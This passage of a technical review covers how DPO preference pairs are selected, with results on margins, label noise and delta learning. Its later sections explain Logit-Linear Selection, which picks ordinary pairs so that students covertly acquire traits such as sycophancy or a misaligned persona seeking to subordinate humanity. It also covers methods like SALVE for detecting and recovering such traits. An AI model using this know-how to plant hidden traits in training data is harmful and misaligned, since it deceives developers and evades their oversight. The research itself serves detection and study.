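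$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{validation}},\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d) \big\rangle$$

Here ℓ(d) is the DPO loss on pair d, and the other loss is the average over a set of held-out pairs. If the influence is positive, a small training step on pair d also lowers the held-out loss.

Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third, using models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Only training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss on 300 separate test pairs. Training on the lowest third raised this loss. The highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, while the average implicit margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model greatly widens the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others.

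Computing the influence of these 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on one GPU for the 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced influence with two faster measures, which together took five minutes. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a model trained on the held-out pairs. Their final rule keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both measures.

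Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced DOTA in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), for training in which the model writes its own responses. They argue that a pair with a wide reward gap is of little use if the model has already learned the preference, so DOTA looks for pairs with large gradients instead. It estimates the size of a gradient from the probabilities that the current model gives the two responses. It leaves out the reference model because its effect is negligible while the two models stay close.

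DOTA also selects questions before the model has answered them, which avoids generating responses that will not be used. It cut total compute to about a third for Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, with results on 13 tasks comparable to those from the full set of questions. However, a step with a large gradient does not necessarily improve the model. A mislabelled pair can also have a large gradient, so the method depends on accurate labels.

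### How much selection helps

The table compares four of these rules on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, except in the last row, which gives win rates on the original AlpacaEval against the model before preference training. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Pairs kept | Share | Model | Random subset | All pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
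| Large gaps on both measures (Deng and colleagues) | 10% | Llama 3 8B | 12.3% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| Smallest implicit margins (Qi and colleagues) | 10% | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Lowest held-out loss (Gao and colleagues) | 50% | Llama 3 8B | Not reported | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Middle of two measures (Zhang and colleagues) | 64% | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 78.4% | 87.1% |

A random subset is a fairer baseline for a selected subset than the full dataset is, because training on fewer pairs can help by itself. On the Skywork preference dataset, models trained by Qi and colleagues scored 18.1% with all pairs, 19.6% with a random tenth and 20.6% with the selected tenth. More than half of the improvement therefore came from using less data. On Reddit summaries, Deng and colleagues got a win rate of 47% with 2,000 random pairs and 37% with the full dataset. This fits the earlier finding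 that DPO can over-optimise within a fraction of an epoch.

On UltraFeedback, the rules of Deng and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues produced clear gains over a random subset, while the smallest-margin rule gained less than one point. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on only the pairs their rule had discarded, and the model's win rate was 61%.

Gao and colleagues took their DPO score from the paper that introduced SimPO, so differences in set-up may explain part of their gain. But in their own runs, which used four models and two datasets, easy pairs consistently produced better models than randomly ordered pairs. Training in order of difficulty made little further difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving the difficult pairs out.

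A subset chosen for DPO can also work well with other objectives. Training on the pairs that BeeS selected gave better results than training on the full dataset with IPO, KTO and SLiC, and the gain with IPO was more than 12 points.

### Why the advice conflicts

The disagreement is greatest over pairs with low implicit margins. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways and had GPT-4 judge the results.

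| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward model gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

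Training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave very poor results on all three datasets. Qi and colleagues' rule starts with such pairs, yet on UltraFeedback, training on the pairs it selected worked as well as training on the full dataset.

One likely reason is that the two teams computed the margins with different policies and reference models. Deng and colleagues used a selector trained on a random sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin marked a pair that went against the dataset's general pattern, often because its label was wrong. Qi and colleagues used a model from another project, so a negative margin meant only that the model's earlier training had moved it away from the label.

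An easy pair can have a low margin and so look difficult. If the reference model already gave the better answer a much higher probability than the worse one, later training may hardly have changed the ratio between the two.

Qi and colleagues tried three selectors on the Skywork data, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better response. But all three selectors were fully trained public models. A selector trained on the dataset it was selecting from might have produced a worse subset, as happened in Deng and colleagues' work.

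Label noise also affects the advice. The lowest-ranked pairs include both mislabelled and truly difficult ones, in proportions that vary between datasets. Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, than in a smaller, more carefully curated set of about 7,000 pairs. Leaving them out helped on the curated set too, so labelling errors are probably not the only cause of the harm.

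Larger models also seem able to learn from more of the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues found that the best share of the curated set to keep rose from 64% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. In Deng and colleagues' tests, training on a selected tenth of the dataset instead of all of it raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

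Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair's value depends on the model, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. Other results suggest that models differ more in how many difficult pairs they can use than in how they rank pairs. Gao and colleagues trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times on different samples, and all of them learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated. Selecting pairs with a small model is therefore reasonable, although a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with its own ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model.

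Most of this evidence supports discarding the pairs with the lowest implicit margins when the selector has trained on the same dataset. Whether to discard the pairs with the highest margins too is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs with the highest influence, which tend to have high implicit margins, caused overfitting in models that had already trained on the same pairs for at least one epoch. Deng and colleagues trained new models on their subsets for only two epochs, which may have been too few for overfitting to appear.

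### Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. This can show which response makes a pair useful, whereas selecting pairs by the gap between their two responses cannot. The researchers collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the Tulu 3 8B SFT model on different pairs of these responses. Each score is an average of three runs.

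| Chosen and rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best over second best | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| Second best over worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Second worst over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |

Using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected response lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 points. Using the second-worst response instead of the best as the chosen response lowered it by 10.7 points. On GSM8K, the same changes lowered the score by 1.4 and 1.1 points, so the larger effect of changing the chosen response is mainly specific to AlpacaEval.

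These comparisons change both the quality of one response and the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They also tested a form of online DPO that keeps the best responses as the chosen ones and has the model being trained generate the rejected ones. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, because the probabilities must always sum to one. As long as all pairs have about the same weight, the rejected responses therefore contribute almost nothing to the average step, and DPO behaves like SFT on the chosen responses with a small KL penalty. Consistent with this prediction,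 online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8.

Mixing in a small amount of the model's own text helped more. When the model itself wrote the rejected responses in a tenth of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Raising the share to a fifth gave no further improvement.

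### Learning from two weak responses

Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Geng and colleagues found that a model can improve even when both responses in a pair are worse than what it already writes. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough to teach a model, even if imitating the better one would harm it.

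In the simplest experiment, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before further training. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and it wrote far more than any example in the data contained.

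They then took all the prompts in the Tulu 3 preference mix and paired a response from Qwen 2.5 3B with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. The table shows results for the Tulu 3 8B SFT model, with averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Model or training data | Average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the chosen responses | 57.5 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 64.0 |
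| Tulu 3 8B SFT, before DPO | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| + 3B responses over 1.5B responses | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| + original Tulu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

Training on the weak pairs worked as well as training on the original pairs, whose responses came from much stronger models. The trained model also scored well above the model that had written its chosen responses. Pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter models raised the trained model's average score to 59.3, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself averages only 45.8.

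A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain why this is possible. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_c and π_r, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The source of the chosen responses is right 40% of the time, the source of the rejected responses 30%, and the model being trained 60%. The optimal policy is right 70% of the time with β at 1 and 99% with β at 0.1. SFT on the chosen responses would instead lower the model's accuracy towards 40%. The formula describes the end of training with unlimited data, so real gains are smaller, but it shows that the accuracy of the chosen responses does not limit the accuracy of the trained model.

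Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher. The two teachers' errors partly cancel, and in high dimensions the remaining error is mostly unrelated to the student's errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, a student that is 80% accurate would improve by learning from at least 90% of the possible pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, provided that training stops early enough.

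To find out how large the difference must be, they built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until their quality roughly matched that of the model being trained, and made little difference beyond that.

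Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion version. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the fall was unusually harmful because even the rejected responses were much better than the model's own, so training suppressed good behaviour.

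The two studies started from the same SFT model, and their conclusions differ partly because they used different responses. Most of Pan and colleagues' improvement could come from imitation, since their best responses were much better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues used responses that were too weak for imitation to help. Training on their weak pairs gave about the same AlpacaEval 2 score as training on Pan and colleagues' best-over-worst pairs (36.1 against 36.5), though with over six times as many prompts. Strong chosen responses therefore help but are not essential, as long as the rejected ones are clearly worse.

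### Flipped and unreliable labels

Reversing every label tests whether a model learns from the preference itself or from further training on similar text. When Geng and colleagues reversed the heading pairs, the average number of headings fell from 5.9 to 1.1. It hardly changed when both responses in a pair had the same number of headings. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, which raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2.

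Training statistics do not reveal bad labels. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell about as fast for models trained on the pairs with the most negative margins as for models trained on those with the most positive margins, but the models differed greatly in quality.

Gao and colleagues tested whether difficult pairs are simply mislabelled. They flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of the curated dataset, but performance still dropped when a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached those pairs in training. They conclude that most of the pairs are correct but too hard for the model. The test does not fully support this, because flipping a mixed group corrects some labels and corrupts others. The test rules out only the possibility that nearly all the labels were wrong.

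They also compared selection on UltraFeedback with two ways of handling label noise. The first flips a label when a reward model scores the rejected response higher, and the second uses soft labels based on an assumed 40% error rate. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO with disputed labels flipped | 15.4% | 19.1% |
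| DPO with soft labels | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Correcting labels helped much less than removing pairs. Either few of the harmful pairs were mislabelled, or the reward model failed to find the ones that were.

DPO can tolerate a fair number of disputed labels if the labels are right overall. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that Geng and colleagues had assigned by model size. When they trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses, the average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size-based labels. None of these experiments randomly flipped an increasing share of the labels, so they do not show how much label noise DPO can tolerate.

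### What benchmark averages hide

Those two sets of labels differ on about a fifth of the pairs, and the resulting models' average scores differ by only half a point. Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more. GPT-4o's labels raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.1 to 29.9.

Selecting a subset can also remove most of the examples that teach a particular skill. Qi and colleagues used their selected tenth of the Skywork data to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B. It scored 75.9% overall on RewardBench, close to the 78.1% achieved with the full dataset. But its accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%, while its accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 68.9% to 77.9%. Anyone planning to use this model to judge mathematics or code would need the separate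 scores.

Pan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. Training on pairs with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 20.9 but lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 72.3. When the second-worst response was chosen instead, the AlpacaEval 2 score still rose, but only to 15.2, and the IFEval score fell to 66.5.

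AlpacaEval can also dominate an average, because its scores change much more than other benchmarks' scores. It accounts for about a third of the total gain from Geng and colleagues' weak pairs, and for nearly all of the small lead those pairs have over the original Tulu 3 data. Its scores also depend heavily on the evaluation set-up. The Tulu 3 8B SFT model scored 12.7 in Pan and colleagues' tests and 12.2 in Geng and colleagues', but only 2.6 in Qi and colleagues', which used GPT-4o as the judge.

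Choosing which pairs to train on can have side effects that benchmark scores don't show. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses, which they say may be due to bias in the data. Researchers have also deliberately selected subsets of pairs that teach a model a trait the usual benchmarks don't measure.

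## Experiments that select pairs to produce a hidden trait

A subset of ordinary preference pairs can teach a language model to reply in Spanish even though every response in the subset is in English. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produced this and similar effects in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* using Logit-Linear Selection (LLS). LLS scores each pair using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that describes the desired trait. A model then trains on the highest-scoring pairs without the system prompt. LLS does not change the responses or their labels.

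LLS grew out of research on subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, a teacher model with a system prompt about loving owls writes lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists then names owls as its favourite animal more often. When Anthropic paired teachers and students built on different base models, the students did not reliably acquire the preference. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share a starting checkpoint. By contrast, LLS needs no specially written text, and its effects transfer between model families.

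### The log-linear hypothesis

Aden-Ali and colleagues start from a hypothesis about log-probabilities. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt x and a response y, they assume that

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x, y) \rangle$$

The vector φ(s) represents the system prompt, and ψ(x, y) represents the user's prompt and the response together. Each vector has about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts, so the hypothesis is strong.

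The same claim can be stated in terms of a table with a row for every system prompt, a column for every combination of prompt and response, and a log-probability in each cell. If it holds, the table has approximately low rank, meaning that a limited number of rows can be combined to approximate all the others. Researchers call this property low logit rank.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty measured it in 2025 on samples of such tables from a range of language models. Shetty (2026) summarises the results in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The approximation error fell as a power law in the number of dimensions, and this pattern held when they scaled the samples up by as much as 16 times. The property emerged early in pretraining and was absent from untrained networks. Different models also shared many linear relations between rows.

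Under the hypothesis, adding a system prompt shifts every log-probability in a simple way:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \langle v, \psi(x, y) \rangle, \qquad v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$$

Here ∅ is the empty system prompt, and v is the direction in which the instruction moves the model. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) make a second assumption, that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅) and leaves the response vectors ψ(x, y) almost unchanged. Under this assumption, if the training data push φ(∅) along v, the model will behave as though it had the system prompt.

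### Scoring a pair with a system prompt

The LLS score of a pair is the amount by which the system prompt increases the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one:

$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\big]$$

Grouping the terms by response instead gives

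$$w = \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

The score w is the log-ratio gap h, with the prompted model as the policy and the same model without the prompt as the reference. The prompted model's DPO loss on the pair is therefore −log σ(βw). A high score means the prompted model fits the pair well without any training.

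The following invented example scores four pairs with an instruction to reply in Spanish. All eight responses are in English, and β is 0.1.

| Pair | Chosen log-probability, without and with the instruction | Rejected log-probability, without and with the instruction | Score | Tokens in both responses | Score per token | DPO loss of the prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40, −52 | −38, −56 | 6 | 60 | 0.100 | 0.437 |
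| B | −60, −85 | −55, −70 | −10 | 80 | −0.125 | 1.313 |
| C | −30, −41 | −33, −45 | 1 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.644 |
| D | −90, −118 | −80, −120 | 12 | 240 | 0.050 | 0.263 |

The instruction makes every English response less likely. In pair A, it lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 12 and the rejected response's by 18, so the chosen response gains 6 relative to the rejected one. Training on pair A teaches the student to prefer the response that conflicts less with the instruction.

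LLS divides each score by the length of the responses, discards pairs with negative scores and keeps a fixed share of the rest, choosing those with the highest scores. Dividing by length changes the order. Pair D has the lowest loss, but pair A has the highest score per token, so LLS would keep A if it kept only one pair.

### How weak correlations add up

Write d for a pair's difference vector, ψ(x, y_chosen) − ψ(x, y_rejected). Under the hypothesis, the pair's score is approximately ⟨v, d⟩. All pairs have equal weight at the first DPO step, so if φ(∅) is the only thing that training changes, the step moves it by ηβ/2 times the average difference vector. The movement along v is then

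$$\langle v, \Delta\phi(\varnothing) \rangle \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

The student moves towards the trait in proportion to the average score of its training pairs, even if no single pair shows the trait.

Suppose each selected pair's difference vector has a trait component of 0.05 along v and a component of 1 in some unrelated direction. Over 25,000 pairs, the trait components add up to 1,250. If the unrelated components point in random directions, their sum has a length of about 158. Real pairs also share other directions, such as accuracy, so the student learns those too.

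Aden-Ali and colleagues also prove a result about the end of training, assuming that the selecting model is close to the student's reference model and that log-probabilities are approximately linear. Under these assumptions, any policy that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs has log-ratio gaps whose correlation with those of the prompted model is above a fixed positive level. This guarantees that the student moves in roughly the right direction, but not that it shows the trait as strongly as the prompted model does.

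### The selection experiments

Aden-Ali and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B Instruct to score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, the preference data from Ivison and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO, and kept the top tenth. They then removed examples directly related to the system prompt to test whether the remaining pairs could still pass on the hidden trait.

| Trait | System prompt | Filter | Measurement without the system prompt |
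|---|---|---|---|
| Animal preference | Love a certain animal and bring it up in everything | No example mentions the animal | Share of answers that mention it |
| Language | Reply only in a certain language | English examples only | Share of answers in that language |
| Misaligned persona | Act as an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | General rule only | Answers that a model judges to be misaligned |

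For the first two traits, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge prompts, such as a request to explain personal budgeting. In one answer, a student trained on pairs selected for elephants warned that large unexpected bills were "the elephant in the bushes". Students also replied in languages absent from their training data and took on the harmful persona.

The language experiment is the most convincing evidence that the trait was hidden, because its English-only dataset contains no Spanish replies. Removing every mention of an animal is a weaker control, since related subjects can remain. Visible traces of a misaligned persona are even harder to rule out, because an ordinary pair might reward a harsher or more domineering answer. One of the test questions also asked the model to imagine ruling a kingdom and facing challenges to its authority, which encourages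 a despotic reply. Comparing the model with one trained on random pairs is therefore especially important for this trait.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that a selected subset also had its effect on students whose architecture differed from the selecting model's. Syla and Li attribute this to the response vectors ψ(x, y), which they assume are roughly the same in all models, so a pair that points towards Spanish in one model should do so in another. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it requires the selecting model to be close to the student's reference model.

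### Why pairs suit selection better than single responses

The same idea applies to SFT data, where each response's score is the change in its log-probability when the system prompt is added. Aden-Ali and colleagues expected selection to work less well on this data because SFT datasets are less diverse and their responses all tend to reflect what the dataset was built to teach.

In the Spanish example, the instruction lowers the log-probability of all eight responses, so each has a negative score on its own. Fine-tuning on even the best of them would push the student away from Spanish. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score removes the effect of what the two share, including being in English, and the difference can be positive or negative. A large preference dataset therefore contains pairs that lean slightly towards almost any trait.

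### Recovering the trait as text

If a system prompt can be used to select a dataset, it may also be possible to infer the prompt from the dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces a method for this, Search-Aided Latent Verbalization (SALVE). It searches for a system prompt that lowers the training loss while the model's parameters stay frozen.

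SALVE first puts 256 trainable vectors where the system prompt would go and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the DPO loss on the pairs. These vectors do not correspond to words, so SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. The reply is often generic, such as a statement that the model is a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best drafts, measures the loss with each extended draft as the system prompt, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

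Hu and colleagues used LLS, with OLMo 2 1B Instruct as the scoring model, to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs to produce sycophancy and another 25,000 to produce misalignment. They trained five student models on each subset: the scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Rnj-1. After DPO on the selected pairs, the students showed more of the intended trait than both the original models and models trained on a random subset. This supports the claim that the effects transfer between model families. The scoring model was also much smaller than the one Aden-Ali and colleagues had used.

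They then ran SALVE three times per student model on each subset. To score a recovered prompt, they gave it to a language model that had not been told the trait and asked for five predictions of how training might have changed the student. A second model checked whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost every student model, at least one of the three runs produced a high-scoring prompt, while prompts recovered from random pairs nearly always scored close to zero. One prompt recovered from the misalignment data contains the words "Your sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others".

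The recovered prompts also contain invented material. One from the sycophancy data contains a promise to give only compliments, followed by "I'm very judgmental about carbs". Prompts from Qwen 2.5 sometimes switch to Chinese. An auditor who did not know the trait would have to decide which details came from the data and which of several runs to trust.

Theory only partly supports the method on preference data. Hu and colleagues prove that the original system prompt minimises the loss if each pair has a soft label of σ(βw) instead of a definite winner. Pair A in the Spanish example would have a soft label of 0.65, and its loss would be lowest for a prompt that produced a gap of exactly 6. Pairs in real LLS subsets have a definite winner, so a gap of 20 gives a lower loss than a gap of 6, and an exaggerated version of the original prompt could fit better than the original. The proof also assumes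 that the same model selects the pairs and recovers the prompt, and it does not rule out other prompts that fit equally well.

In a separate test on number sequences, SALVE identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other methods, which search for a prompt without having the model put trained vectors into words, never identified it. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that barely changed the Llama students trained on it. Different training methods then brought out the preference in those students too, so a dataset can carry a trait that one training run does not reveal.

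Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that they had built to contain a hidden effect. A single prompt can describe much less than a model can learn from training, so it may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. If the recovered prompt is harmless, that is therefore weak evidence that the data are harmless.

### Biased judges

A judge with a hidden preference can have a similar effect when it labels responses that another model has written. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B model write five number sequences for each prompt and used a second copy of the model as the judge. They measured how much each sequence's log-probability rose when the judge had a system prompt about loving a certain animal. The sequence with the largest rise became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest rise the rejected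 response. This gives each prompt the pair with the highest possible LLS score, before any adjustment for length.

The researchers trained the student on up to 10,000 examples with SFT or 30,000 pairs with DPO, then asked it to pick a favourite from five animals. The table shows the change in the student's preference for the judge's animal, in points relative to a control model whose judge had no bias. In the swapped condition, the chosen and rejected responses change places, and SFT trains on the response the judge least preferred.

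| Animal | SFT | SFT, swapped | DPO | DPO, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

Swapping the labels reversed the direction of the effect in every case, which is good evidence that the judge's choices caused it. DPO had a much larger effect than SFT for cats and lions, but neither had much effect for pandas. In a second round, the trained student wrote new sequences for the judge. For all three animals, the difference between the normal and swapped models grew with SFT and shrank with DPO.

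Magistrali and colleagues describe a preference label as a channel that carries one bit per example. Their judge had more influence than that, because it also decided which two of the five sequences to use. There are 20 ways to pick a chosen and a rejected response from five, which corresponds to about 4.3 bits.

The effect was far less reliable when the judge stated in writing which of two sequences it preferred, as ordinary AI judges do. Training on the labels did not work as intended when the judge had only the system prompt. The normal model favoured the target animal more than the swapped model did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Labels from a judge fine-tuned to love the animal worked better for lions and pandas, but not for cats. These experiments show that preference labels can carry a hidden trait, but not that biased judges often pass one on in normal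 use.

### How well the log-linear account explains the effects

As the hypothesis predicted, selection worked on ordinary preference data, for varied traits and across model families. It is less clear that low logit rank is the reason. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, reports a power law for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on Wikipedia text, where a few dimensions are enough to approximate the table to 99%. But the slides leave open whether low rank or something else explains subliminal effects.

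LLS depends on small differences between large numbers, so an approximation can describe the table well overall and still give the wrong sign for many pairs. If a response has a log-probability of −100, a 1% error is one point, as large as pair C's score in the Spanish example. Averaging over thousands of pairs helps only if the errors are mostly unrelated. Such errors would weaken the explanation but not the scores, because LLS computes the scores from the model's actual probabilities.

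A replication trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and learn a correction to them. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have. The researchers kept the top 5% of pairs for an owl prompt and tuned the learning rate separately at each rank. The trained model mentioned owls in short stories more often at higher ranks, which the account does not obviously predict.

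Fine-tuning on 10,000 number sequences had given the opposite result: models with low-rank adapters acquired the trait, and those with high-rank adapters did not. If a trait is a single direction, a low-rank adapter should be enough to learn it. The two experiments used different models and animals, and the trend with LLS did not appear when the researchers asked for a favourite animal in one word. The researchers could not explain the reversal.

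Aden-Ali and colleagues trained with a low β and a high learning rate, so the same pairs may have a weaker effect on a model trained with a higher β or a lower learning rate.

### How much selection it takes, and whether it can happen by accident

The experiments on Tulu 2.5 kept between 3% and 10% of the pairs. If scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 3.4%, the share that Hu and colleagues kept, average about 2.2. Keeping 3.4% instead of 10% therefore raises the average score only modestly and leaves a third as many pairs to train on. A random subset of a large dataset would average close to zero, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a strong effect.

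Ordinary selection rules are not random, however. Some rank pairs by implicit reward margin, which is also a log-ratio gap, but computed with a DPO-trained model in place of the prompted one. On the log-linear account, keeping the pairs with the largest margins should move the student towards whatever distinguishes that trained model from its reference model, including traits nobody meant to select. The experiments on selection by difficulty mostly reported benchmark scores, which might not reveal such a change.

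A dataset can also favour a trait before anyone selects pairs from it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* applied LLS to the part of Olmo 3's preference data that pairs a large model's responses with a small model's. The researchers compared students trained on the 25,000 pairs that scored highest for sycophancy with students trained on 25,000 random pairs. Across a range of settings like those of Aden-Ali and colleagues, selection raised sycophancy by less than three percentage points. With Olmo 3's own settings, selection made no difference, although both students were more sycophantic than any trained with the earlier settings. The same test on Tulu 2.5 reproduced the original LLS effect.

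The researchers attribute the contrast to a sycophancy signal spread across the Olmo 3 pairs. If every pair in a dataset scores between 0.4 and 0.6 for a trait, the highest-scoring pairs are hardly better than a random sample, but any large sample teaches the trait. If scores instead range evenly from −1 to 1, a random sample averages zero, so teaching the trait depends on selection. LLS can therefore fail to strengthen a trait because the whole dataset already teaches it.

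## How developers of open models use preference training

Olmo 3 (Ettinger and colleagues) is one of the few models whose developers have published their preference pairs, training code and a checkpoint from each stage. It has two main versions, Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which does not. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, the developers used a language model to score responses.

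Most developers of open reasoning models at the time skipped preference training, which they saw mainly as a way to match human tastes. Ettinger and colleagues used it to improve reasoning.

### Building the Olmo 3 pairs

Ettinger and colleagues labelled the Think pairs based on model size, choosing the response from Qwen3 32B over the one from Qwen3 0.6B, as in the delta learning experiments. Using a judge would have required a varied pool of models that reveal their reasoning, and few open models did. They filtered the chosen responses for irrelevant topics and mentions of other developers' models, but left the rejected responses unfiltered because mistakes in them might make the contrast more useful. Experiments with long reasoning took a lot of compute, so they compared mixes of prompts using short answers and generated reasoning only for the three best mixes.

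For Instruct, they combined pairs judged by GPT-4.1 with pairs from the same two Qwen models, run with reasoning switched off. Their first judged pairs worked no better than the data for OLMo 2, the previous release, despite using a newer judge and newer models. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7B model.

| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
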